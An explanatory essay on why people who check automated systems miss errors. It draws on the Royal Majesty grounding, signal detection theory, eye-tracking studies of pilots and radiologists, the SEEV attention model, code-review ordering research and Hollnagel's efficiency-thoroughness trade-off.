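# Why people who check automated work miss errors in places they do not habitually check

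## What a reviewer does, and three ways an error gets past one

A reviewer is someone who checks the work or behaviour of an automated system and can correct or reject it. Pilots do this with autopilots, radiologists with software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, and a growing number of office workers with text and code from AI systems. Reviewers miss errors, especially where they are not used to finding them. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied this problem for decades, mostly in settings where a missed error can cause serious damage.

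### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The weather was clear and the sea was calm. The officers on the bridge believed the ship was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

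The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traces the accident to an antenna cable in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable's connection to the GPS receiver came apart. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only heading and speed. The autopilot could not detect the change. For the next 33 hours it steered by a position that did not account for wind or current, while an east-northeasterly wind pushed the ship steadily off its track.

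The bridge had a second, independent position receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. After the grounding it showed the ship's true position. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that he thought of Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The other two watch officers said that they did compare the two, and the chief officer said they differed by about a mile at 5 and 6 p.m. His figure is hard to reconcile with the ship's position within the next two hours, when it passed a buoy that he took for the one at the entrance to the shipping lane but that was probably a different buoy 15 miles away. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The officers also didn't notice that the depth alarm was set to 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3 metres, which might have given 40 minutes' warning.

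The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the master required. But they took the position from the GPS, which also fed the electronic map, so the chart and map agreed even though both were wrong. The GPS screen showed two small abbreviations, "SOL" and "DR", which meant that the receiver had no valid satellite position and was using dead reckoning. All the watch officers knew what these meant, and all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. They had often seen them before, during brief losses of signal, and the NTSB suspected that they had learned to pay the abbreviations little attention.

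Some warnings did reach the second officer. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights (radio towers on Nantucket, not normally visible from the lane), and finally blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He also failed to find the next buoy in the lane but told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

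### From doing the task to checking it

Before automation, the NTSB observed, a watch officer gathered information about the ship's surroundings and used it to steer. On the Royal Majesty the officer mainly watched equipment that did both. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described the same change in factories and cockpits, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the result and take over when it fails. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, Bainbridge argued, monitoring them is impossible because the human has no better standard to judge them by. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because they can copy down figures without taking them in, which fairly describes the hourly fixes on the Royal Majesty.

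Researchers often call the resulting mistakes omission errors and commission errors. A person makes an omission error by failing to act on a problem because the automated system did not point it out, and a commission error by following the system's advice when it is wrong. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka used a simulated flight task in which an automated aid announces when the needle of a gauge enters a red zone. If the aid stays silent and the person overlooks a needle in the red, that is an omission error. If the aid announces a red needle while the gauge shows a normal one, and the person still presses a button in response, that is a commission error. Skitka attributes both to automation bias, which is using a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself.

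The Royal Majesty had both, more or less. The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, and its silence reassured the crew. The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, but once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed readings, the two positions could hardly differ. The map showed the ship on course, and the officers relied on it.

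These terms don't specify where the human check failed. Skitka raised this question about commission errors, where a person who follows an aid's bad advice may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked but given it less weight than the aid.

### Hits, misses and where a miss comes from

The rest of the basic vocabulary comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of how people judge whether something is present. For example, an airport X-ray screener must stop any bag with a weapon in it. Stopping such a bag is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping a harmless bag is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection. Sensitivity is how well the screener can tell the two kinds of bag apart. The criterion is how suspicious a bag has to look before the screener stops it.

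Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose the screener stops 84% of the bags with weapons and 16% of the harmless ones. A supervisor then asks for more caution, and the figures become 93% and 31%. More weapons are caught, but the screener has not become any better at recognising them. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It comes to about 2 both times. Only the criterion has moved, and the price is nearly twice as many harmless bags to open.

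People do shift their criterion in this way. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, a study of ten people on an inspection task, found that they adjusted their criterion to the probabilities and costs involved, although they often fell back on simpler rules. Sensitivity is harder to change, but training can improve it. In *Two-component model of security inspection*, Ghylin, Drury and Schwaninger tested 416 airport screeners on 40 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a bomb. Screeners who had completed a computer training course distinguished bags with bombs from bags without them far better than those who had not.

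A baggage screener can miss a pistol by never looking at the corner of the bag where it is, or by looking straight at it and taking it for a hairdryer. Both count as misses, but advice that would help with one wouldn't help with the other, so researchers in industrial inspection split the task into search and decision. Drury (1975), in *Inspection of Sheet Materials*, ran separate experiments on each with flat glass. In one, inspectors searched a sheet for known faults. In the other, they looked directly at a small dot and judged whether it was above or below the permitted standard. Drury then combined the two results to predict performance in the factory.

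Ghylin and colleagues found the same split between search and decision in response times. In their model, the chance of having found the bomb rises quickly with time, which reflects search, and then levels off at a ceiling that reflects decision. Ten more seconds help a screener who has not yet looked at the bomb, but not one who has already mistaken it for something else. The model fitted the screeners' data fairly well, with an average r² of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect fit).

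Radiology research divides misses more finely. Kundel and colleagues recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician's eyes never rested on the nodule. In 25%, they rested on it briefly and moved on, and in 45% they stayed or came back, but the clinician still did not report it (Wu and Wolfe, 2019, *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*). Kundel's group interpreted these as failures of search, recognition and decision, respectively.

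The cut-off between the last two is uncertain. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, the researchers set it at 600 milliseconds of looking within 2.8 degrees of the nodule. A later review, *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, argues that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so a single cut-off may put some misses in the wrong class. The proportions also vary with the task. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in one kind of virtual colon examination there were almost no search failures, and most misses were failures of recognition. The figures of 30, 25 and 45 are therefore best taken as evidence that all three failures are common, not as estimates for other work.

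### Three chances, multiplied

The same division works for any review. To catch an error, a reviewer has to look at the place where it is, notice it, and then do something about it. Hence:

chance of catching an error = chance that the reviewer looks at its place × chance of noticing it, having looked × chance of acting on it, having noticed

On the Royal Majesty, the Loran-C reading and the depth alarm's setting failed at the first factor, the letters on the GPS screen failed at the second, and the lookouts' reports failed at the third.

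In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer checking a long report reads nearly all of the argument but opens only one reference in twenty to see whether the source supports the claim. Once the reviewer looks at an error, they are as likely to notice it and act on it in a reference as in the argument.

| Invented example | Looks | Notices | Acts | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 68% |
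| References | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.95 | about 4% |
| References, with flawless attention to those opened | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5% |
| References, with half of them opened | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 38% |

The third row matters most. Telling this reviewer to concentrate harder can raise the share of reference errors caught from about 4% to at most 5%, because 95% of those errors are in references the reviewer never opens. Opening half of the references, with no more care than before, would catch ten times as many errors as the reviewer catches now. In the argument, though, more than half of the missed errors are ones the reviewer read and did not notice, so closer reading would help.

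The reviewer cannot see any of this. Someone who finds two thirds of the errors in the argument has good reason to feel competent, and finds almost no errors in the references to suggest otherwise.

A low first figure does not necessarily mean negligence. Wu and Wolfe give the example of looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen. Nobody searches the floor, so a sensible search fails on the rare day when the grinder is there. Radiologists also look at less of an image as they gain expertise. Whether checking one reference in twenty is sensible depends on how many of the references are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does, and the multiplication includes neither.

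The product describes a finished review exactly, provided that each proportion counts only the errors that passed the previous step. Using it as a forecast assumes that the other factors stay the same when one changes, which may not hold. A reviewer who starts opening references may be bad at it at first, or may run short of time and read the argument more quickly. So the 38% in the table could easily be too high.

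Whether a second look helps depends on why the first one failed. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish random misses from misses that happen every time a target is in a particular spot. If the misses in the invented example were all random, a second pass of the same quality would raise the share of errors caught from 68% to 90% in the argument and from about 4% to 7% in the references. Even 7% is too high for a reviewer who leaves the same references closed both times, because the second pass will catch no more of the errors in them than the first.

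## Where reviewers look, and how the habit forms

A reviewer who opens one reference in twenty probably never chose that rate. It settles over time, depending on what earlier looks turned up, how the work is laid out and how much effort each look takes. Researchers use the term "sampling" for looking at a source of information from time to time instead of continuously. A habitual check is a place or feature that a reviewer inspects routinely, without deciding to each time. Much of the research on how often people look at each source goes back to experiments with dials.

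### Watching dials

Nobody can read two widely separated instruments at once, so a person watching several has to decide how often to look at each. The psychologist John Senders took a rule from communications engineering. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate readings, an observer needs at least two readings for every cycle of the signal's fastest component. If the frequency of that component, called the signal's bandwidth, is W cycles per second, the observer should look 2W times a second. That means looking at a dial with a bandwidth of 0.5 once a second, and at a dial with a bandwidth of 0.05 once every ten seconds.

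In an experiment Senders published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days. They pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, while a camera filmed their eyes. The number of looks per second at a dial rose with the bandwidth of its signal, W, in an almost perfectly straight line, 0.05 + 2.44W, which was fairly close to the rule.

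Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, extended the work for NASA. With six dials and five high-school students, the rate of looking again rose in a straight line with W, but much less steeply, at 0.18 + 0.61W looks per second. At that rate, people look at the slowest dial (W = 0.03) every 5 seconds, though every 17 would be enough, and at the fastest (W = 0.48) about every 2 seconds, though the rule would mean one look a second. Senders suggested that people forget what a slow dial showed and look again to refresh their memory. They may also read a pointer's speed along with its position, in which case half as many looks are enough and the rate for the fastest dial is about right.

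The NASA report also proposed that what a person sees in one look affects how soon they look again. Senders could not test this because the equipment of the time did not synchronize recordings of the pointers and the eyes. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter tested it in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018) with 86 students at Delft University of Technology, who each watched seven 90-second videos of six dials. Averaged over time, the students' looks followed nearly the same line as in the 1960s. From moment to moment, though, they were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. When a slow dial's pointer moved quickly, it drew about as many looks as the fast dials did.

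Placement mattered too. The slope of the line was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the display and 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement. Moving the slowest dial from a corner to the top middle roughly doubled how often participants looked at it, from 0.13 to 0.25 times a second, although its signal was no faster. Still, they caught only 16% of the threshold crossings there, the lowest figure for any of the 42 dials in the experiment.

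Senders had insisted that the theory applied only to skilled observers: "No novices need apply." The Delft students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial, and their slope rose only from 0.61 to 0.68 over the seven videos. Eisma and colleagues conclude that people mostly respond to what they see of a dial in their peripheral vision, and that learning adds little. This limits what the dial studies can explain about documents, because a wrong reference doesn't move or drift towards a line. Without such a cue, a reviewer has to rely on expectation, and experience presumably matters more than it did in Delft.

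### The SEEV model

Counting how often people look at an instrument is not enough to tell why they look at it. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and used the number of looks to measure each instrument's importance. Neville Moray later objected that the pilots might have looked often at some instruments only because their pointers moved fast. By then designers had used Fitts's results to put the most-watched instruments in the middle of the panel. The Delft results suggest that pilots would look at them even more often there.

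The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues separated these influences in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They give the chance of looking at an area A as

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V.

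S is salience, how strongly something in the area, such as a flashing light, stands out. EF is the effort of moving attention there. EX is how often the person expects something new there, and V is how much it matters to see it. The small letters are weights for how strongly each factor affects the person. To find V, the modeller multiplies the importance of each task by the area's relevance to it and adds up the results. If avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and the front window's relevance to it is 0.6, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2 and the window's relevance to it is 0.1, the window's V is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

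There is also a multiplicative version. Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues, in *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, write it as

P(A) = S × EX × V − EF,

where V is again relevance times priority.

In this hypothetical example, the reviewer of the long report believes the references matter exactly as much as the argument. The scores are invented, and all weights are set to 1. Neither the references nor the argument stands out on the page, so salience has no effect (0 in the sum, 1 in the product). Continuing to read the argument takes little effort, while checking a reference means finding the source and reading it.

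| Invented example | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Additive score | Multiplicative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| References, at first | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| References, after a long run without errors | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

Converting the additive scores into shares gives the references 22% of the reviewer's looks at first and 6% after a long run without errors, even though the reviewer still considers them just as important. In the multiplicative version, the references score below zero from the start, so the reviewer never opens one.

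The choice of version matters most when a reviewer expects to find nothing in a particular place. In the additive version, the reviewer can still return to check it if they think a miss would be serious enough. In the multiplicative version they can't, because an expectation of zero times any value is zero.

The model has predicted well how people divide their looks among a few large areas. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) reports that it accounted for more than 90% of the variance in looking time across areas in studies of light aircraft, and 75% in the cockpit of a Boeing 747. It did much worse on individual objects when Cassavaugh and colleagues tested it on eight experienced drivers in a simulator. With the view divided into the road ahead, the dashboard and everything else, it accounted for 75% of the variance. For individual vehicles, signs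 and lights at intersections, it accounted for about 3%, no better than a version with random scores. The scores for those objects came from a survey of other drivers, so one possible reason is that people cannot report accurately what draws their eyes. Another is that nothing dangerous happened at the intersections, and a brief glance at each vehicle was enough.

The influences also overlap. A fast-moving pointer is more salient and more likely to show something new, and people may also consider it more important. So the table can explain how a reviewer comes to skip the references, but it isn't suitable for predicting how many the reviewer will open.

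### What airline pilots watch

The officers of the Royal Majesty overlooked two small abbreviations on the GPS screen. Airliners have a similar display, the flight mode annunciator, which uses abbreviations to show the current modes of the autopilot and automatic throttle. These modes determine what the aircraft will do next.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens published a study in 2007 of how closely pilots watch cockpit automation. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given as the analysis was beginning, describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers who flew the 747-400 for two US airlines made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator. During the flight, the researchers changed the runway and altitude instructions, which forced the pilots to reset the automation. Three times, they also altered the mode display to show a mode that did not belong in that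 phase of the flight.

In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Sarter (2024) reports that the pilots spent 31% of the time looking at the main flight display, mostly at speed, attitude, altitude and vertical speed, and 25% looking at the map. They looked at the mode display 2.5% of the time, in glances averaging 0.4 seconds. That is roughly one glance every 16 seconds, which isn't obviously negligent. But the pilots frequently failed to verify modes they had selected themselves, and often missed changes the automation made on its own.

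After each of the three false changes, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the display and 8 to 10 did not. Of those who looked, only one noticed that the mode was wrong, and only on one occasion.

In fairness to the pilots, the false modes had no effect on how the aircraft flew. Watching speed and altitude shows a pilot what the aircraft is doing, which is usually a good way to find out whether something is wrong. But it fails when the pilot needs to know the mode before the aircraft's behaviour changes. One of the scenario's altitude changes put the autopilot into a mode that would not start the descent at the planned point unless the pilot took an extra step. Speed and altitude would look normal until that point.

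Later eye-tracking studies broadly agree, though the figures vary. Sarter cites an experiment by Björklund and colleagues (2006) in which 12 professional pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737 from Amsterdam to London. They never visually checked about 40% of 418 mode changes, and they checked changes they had made themselves no more often than automatic ones. In a 2015 NASA study, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the mode display for about 12% of the flight.

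In the talk, Mumaw offered two possible explanations for poor monitoring of modes: pilots might have poor scanning strategies, or they might not know enough about the system. The 2007 study also tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation and found that gaps in their understanding contributed. A pilot who doesn't know that a new cruising altitude can change the mode has no reason to expect a change or look for one. Mumaw said that training for these aircraft covered the basics of the automation and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they had no teacher and too little feedback about the system's state. These pilots can gain years of experience without learning when to look.

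A second pilot does not necessarily check what the first neglects, because two people with the same training and experience can easily neglect the same display. Sarter reports that during approaches, the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring tend to look at much the same things. In a study of 17 Boeing 737 crews, both pilots looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation instrument when the autopilot was flying. Their gaze still differs enough for researchers to tell from it alone which pilot is flying and which is monitoring, according to Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots*. On take-off the two complement each other, with one mainly looking outside and the other covering speed and engines.

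### Targets in unlikely places

Visual search experiments isolate this learning more cleanly than is possible in a cockpit. Chun and Jiang (1998) asked people to find a letter T among scattered Ls. Some arrangements recurred among new ones, each time with the T in the same place. People became faster at finding the T in the repeated arrangements, although afterwards they could not reliably recognize them. In this effect, which psychologists call contextual cueing, the surroundings guide attention to where the target has appeared before, even if the searcher is unaware of it.

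Makovski and Jiang (2010) then moved the T. The advantage shrank as the T appeared further from its usual place. When it swapped places with a nearby L, people took longer to find it than in an arrangement they had never seen. Zellin and colleagues (2013) left the T in its new place through many repetitions, and in one experiment gave people a night's break, but search in those arrangements did not speed up again. The same people had no trouble learning entirely new arrangements.

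These effects amount to fractions of a second, and people nearly always found the T because they knew that every display contained one. A reviewer doesn't know whether the work contains an error, so one who has found nothing in the usual places can reasonably conclude that there are no errors.

People also use what they know to search ordinary scenes. Torralba, Oliva and colleagues (2006) had people search photographs for pedestrians, paintings or mugs. They looked mostly at the heights where such things usually appear, whether or not the picture contained any. Expectations about size matter too. Eckstein and colleagues (2017) showed people scenes containing objects of the wrong size, such as a giant toothbrush beside a bathroom sink. People often missed these objects, sometimes while looking straight at them, even though the objects were larger and easier to see than normal ones.

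Image-recognition networks did not have this difficulty with oversized objects. However, they sometimes misidentified objects that had the target's shape but were an impossible size for the scene, an error people rarely made. Eckstein and colleagues regard the human misses as a by-product of a good strategy, because ignoring anything of the wrong size quickly rules out many false candidates. The strategy leads people to miss the target only when the target itself is the wrong size.

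### Routine in code review

Programmers check one another's work by code review. One programmer proposes changes to a set of files, and others comment before the changes are accepted. On the website GitHub, such a proposal is called a pull request. The comments are an incomplete record of where reviewers paid attention, since a reviewer can read a file closely and have nothing to say.

Part of the pattern comes from the order of the files. *First Come First Served* (2022) found that the later a file appears in a pull request, the fewer comments it gets. The correlation is weak (−0.15), but the order is mostly arbitrary, because GitHub lists files alphabetically by default. Each file also gets less attention when a change is large. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) estimates that each additional file lowers the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%. If that rate holds, ten more files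 lower the odds by about 60%.

*Does Order Matter?* found that files near the top of the list were disproportionately associated with bugs that reviewers had let through, even though those files received more comments. The study's explanation is that many comments concern style or ask for clarification, and that reviewers may comment on a file because it is difficult, yet still miss some of its problems. So there is decent evidence that reviewers favour the top of the list, but much weaker evidence that this makes them miss bugs further down.

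Programmers write test code to check that the rest of a program works. A faulty test can hide a fault in the program and give false confidence to everyone who relies on the test. Reviewers still tend to start with the program itself. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) found that 29% of GitHub reviews dealt with all the tests first, counting only reviews that covered both test and program files and did not follow alphabetical order. Most of the others began with the program files.

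How much reviewers neglect tests depends on the platform they use. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) compared GitHub with an earlier study of Gerrit, a review system in which every change must pass review before it is merged. Gerrit reviewers strongly favoured the program over the tests, while GitHub reviewers wrote fewer comments but divided them more evenly between the two. However, the share of test comments about superficial improvements was higher on GitHub, at 55% compared with 35% on Gerrit, and reviewers gave less attention to finding defects and understanding the code.

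### When the habit outlives its reasons

A reviewer who passes quickly over the tests may have learned from long experience that serious faults are rare there. Or the reviewer may be skimming out of habit, formed when such faults were rare. Both kinds of reviewer check the same files until conditions change. If serious faults in the tests become more common, a reviewer relying on a learned expectation should start checking them more closely, but one acting out of habit may keep skimming.

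Pilots' expectations can change quickly. In a simulator study that Sarter describes, researchers paused the flight and told 12 pilots that a malfunction would follow. When the flight resumed, the pilots looked less at the main flight display and the map and more at the aircraft systems display. A single surprise can have a similar effect. Wickens and colleagues pooled results from flight simulators and found that pilots missed 50% of unexpected events outside the window when the event was the first of the experiment, but 23% when something had already gone wrong. For events inside the cockpit, the rate was 41% in both cases. Equipment may explain part of the difference outside the window, because more of the first-event studies used a display that draws pilots' eyes down into the cockpit.

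Other pilots adapt less. In another study in Sarter's report, 19 first officers monitored four points in a flight that called for prompt action, such as extending the flaps at the right time. Those who succeeded looked more at whichever display held the information they needed, while those who failed showed no clear shift in where they looked from one situation to the next. This does not prove that habit held them back, since they may not have known which display to consult.

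Reviewers can correct their expectations only if they find out that conditions have changed. Suppose one reference in twenty is wrong. A reviewer who opens ten of them has a 60% chance of finding no error, and may sensibly start opening fewer. If a new author or tool later makes one reference in five wrong, a reviewer who now opens almost none is unlikely to notice. Neglected dials are different, because a moving pointer can still catch the eye.

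Checking the same places every year is, in a sense, standard practice in auditing. An accountant who audits the same company every year usually starts from the previous year's file, a practice nicknamed "same as last year". Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are Audit Program Plans Risk-Adjusted?*, compared auditors' plans with the risks the auditors had identified. The plans changed little from year to year and were only weakly related to the risks.

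Starting from last year's plan makes sense as long as the business stays the same, since the plan contains what earlier auditors learned about where errors occur. Automation can make the plan out of date. If a company replaces a bookkeeper who made typing mistakes with software that misclassifies whole categories of payment, an auditor following last year's plan will look for typing mistakes.

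## Efficiency heuristics: the shortcuts that make a check cheaper

Starting from last year's audit plan is an efficiency heuristic, a rule of thumb that saves effort by skipping a step that usually turns out to be unnecessary. In the SEEV model, people are less likely to look somewhere if looking there takes more effort. Safety researchers have studied the role of effort differently, by asking what people leave out at work and how they justify it.

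### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that people constantly adjust their work to the conditions, usually by giving up some thoroughness for efficiency. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO). *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) defines thoroughness as starting an activity only when confident that the conditions are right for it to achieve its aim without unwanted results, and efficiency as using only as much time, money and effort as an acceptable result requires.

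AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of the book, quotes the principle that when productivity demands are high, people cut thoroughness until they meet the productivity goals, and when safety demands are high, they cut efficiency until they meet the safety goals. Hollnagel compares people to a wild bird, which must lower its head to find food and raise it to watch for predators.

Even tiny time savings can matter. In a talk also titled *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) compares two versions of a radio call from an air traffic controller to an arriving aircraft. The standard wording takes 4.7 seconds and a shortened version takes 3.0. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 calls for each, saving one second per call frees more than 11 minutes every hour.

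Hollnagel collected 17 unofficial work rules that people use to justify saving effort by skipping a check.

| Rule | Check it removes | Reviewer of the long report (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | Examining the thing itself and not just its appearance | The reference is neatly formatted, so the source stays closed |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | Today's check, on the strength of earlier ones | The last thirty references were right |
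| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | The reviewer's own first-hand check | The author must have read the sources |
| "It will be checked later by someone else" | The same check, left to the next person | The copy editor will look |
| "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | The test that would tell a Y from a lookalike | The source's title fits the claim |
| "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | Raising a problem after noticing it | A second reviewer saw the odd reference too and let it go |

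The last rule lets an error through because nobody acts after the reviewer notices it, whereas most of the other rules stop the reviewer from looking at all.

Hounsgaard, who works on quality in Danish health care, found several of the rules in a single referral process. General practitioners were supposed to read the full text of a patient's CT scan report, but they read only the headings, which saved time for other patients and normally worked. They expected the headings to mention everything that needed action, but the hospital listed only the main finding related to the suspicion of cancer and left out incidental findings. The spine clinic's doctors were also supposed to assess the scan. They normally looked only at the referral and the patient's age, because they had to deal with every referral the same day and the hospital and the general practitioner had already checked the scan. The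 later doctors could therefore all miss an incidental finding in the report, although everyone had a sensible reason for what they did.

### Satisficing, laziness and rule-breaking

According to Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, the trade-off is more an umbrella for a lot of similar work than a new principle. Its clearest precursor is satisficing, a term that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced in 1956. A person who satisfices sets a standard and takes the first option that meets it, without searching for the best one. Simon and James March later illustrated this with a haystack full of needles. Finding the sharpest needle means examining all of them, but someone who wants to sew can stop at the first one sharp enough. Simon thought that people with limited time and knowledge have to decide most things this way.

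Satisficing is an awkward fit for checking because the reviewer gets no immediate feedback. Someone who picks a needle that seems sharp enough finds out whether it is as soon as they start to sew. A reviewer who stops when the report seems good enough does not find out, because a report with wrong references looks just like one with correct references until somebody opens the sources.

Laziness is at most part of the explanation. Baxter lists a human tendency to follow the line of least effort as one cause of the trade-off, but also lists scarce time, the wish to keep something in reserve for surprises, pressure from colleagues, and organisations that officially put safety first but in practice prioritise punctuality. The general practitioners spent the minutes they saved on other patients. And when employees follow every procedure exactly, work slows down so much that unions use this "work-to-rule"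 as a mild form of strike.

Shortcuts and rule-breaking overlap but are not the same. The hospital's headings followed its agreed procedure, and a reviewer whose employer has never said how many references to open breaks no rule by opening none. When someone does break a rule, it can be hard for an observer to tell whether they ignored it on purpose or forgot. Two researchers ran into this difficulty when they counted skipped checks in airline cockpits.

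### Sixty airline flights

Airline pilots often use a checklist to check work they have already done. One or both pilots first set the switches from memory in a fixed order, called a flow. Then one pilot reads out the most important items, such as "landing gear", and the other is supposed to look at each one and give a set answer, such as "down, three green". For the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however small.

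He recorded 899 deviations, between 1 and 38 per flight: 194 in checklist use, 391 in monitoring and 314 in operating the aircraft. The most common checklist deviation (48 cases) was to skip the flow and set the switches while reading the list, which turned two checks into one. The second most common (43 cases) was to answer without effectively looking. One captain answered "Closed" to the question about the doors while looking down at his flight bag. The first officer noticed that the aft cargo door was open. Not all 43 cases were shortcuts, since another captain looked straight at a switch that was off and answered "On".

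Dismukes and Berman suggest that some pilots answer from memory because they set the switch only moments earlier. The procedures often don't say whether the pilot has to look again. Memory is risky here because a pilot who has set the same switch on thousands of flights can confuse an earlier flight with today's. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a shorter account of the study, adds that many people find it hard to check something carefully twice in quick succession. It warns airlines not to blame the deviations on laziness, because pilots also cope with interruptions, competing tasks and time pressure.

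The other safeguards seldom made up for a skipped check. Crews caught or discussed only 18% of all deviations, including 35% of those in operating the aircraft, 14% in checklists and 6% in monitoring. On 113 occasions a pilot left out a required verification, such as confirming an altitude the other pilot had just entered, and only one of those omissions was caught. Berman could not tell from his seat whether the other pilot had failed to notice or had noticed and kept quiet. Both happen, and in simulator research that the NASA report cites, the most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error they had seen was that it seemed too minor.

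These numbers overstate how poorly the crews performed. More than a third of the monitoring deviations involved a single callout, "1,000 feet to go", which pilots omitted or made late, sometimes because a radio message rightly came first. An earlier study, which probably ignored trivial deviations, found that crews caught 36% of errors. Berman was the only observer, so nobody could test how reliable his counts were. He judged where pilots were looking by the direction of their heads.

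One airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each one wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimated that the average error rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%. The rate varied widely between tasks, though. They estimated that pilots missed the 1,000-feet callout about a third of the time. A highly reliable automatic chime sounds at the same altitude.

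### How harmlessness keeps a shortcut alive

Dismukes and Berman examined the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights. Of these, 460 (89%) had no discernible outcome beyond a slightly weaker safeguard. When a crew forgot the altitude callout, for example, the autopilot still levelled off at the right height. Another 44 put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as a wrongly set system, and 12 led to further errors.

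Aviation's overlapping safeguards work well, but they leave pilots without feedback when they skip a verification. An aircraft reacts immediately to mishandled controls, whereas nothing happens after a skipped verification because the switch was almost certainly in the right position. Dismukes and Berman argue that verification habits can erode in this way without the pilot being aware of it.

Experience can be slow to correct a shortcut. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a switch is in the wrong position on one flight in 1,000, and later safeguards catch nine out of ten of those cases. A pilot who never looks at the switch saves a moment on every flight and suffers for it once in 10,000 flights, which is once in 20 years at 500 flights a year.

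Hollnagel cites a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents in which a circular-saw operator lost a thumb. The operator pushed boards past the blade by hand instead of using the stick provided, and said afterwards that he had always worked this way and never been hurt. He had done it about 20 times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, but that record was weak evidence that the method was safe. If the risk was 1 in 1,500 per board, he had a 37% chance of getting through 1,500 boards unharmed. At 20 boards a day, he would still be injured about once every 75 working days.

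In aviation, missed checks rarely cause an accident, but the accident can be severe. On August 14, 2005, a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Cyprus with its pressurisation system in manual mode, apparently because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed the setting while preparing the cockpit and again on two checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died. On a flight that Berman observed, which ended without an accident, the first officer forgot to put the pressurisation system into flight mode, and both pilots overlooked it on two checklists that covered the panel.

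### When someone else also checks

The shortcut "It has been checked earlier by someone else" can fail even when the earlier check was done. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO’s* (2009), a review of Hollnagel's book, retells the story of a vintage sightseeing plane with unreliable fuel gauges, whose crew dipped the tanks before flights to measure the fuel. The main tanks usually held most of the fuel, but one day most of it was in the auxiliary tanks, which the briefing mentioned without emphasis. The pilot asked whether someone had dipped the main tanks, and the technician truthfully said yes. The engines failed shortly afterwards, and the crew made an emergency landing.

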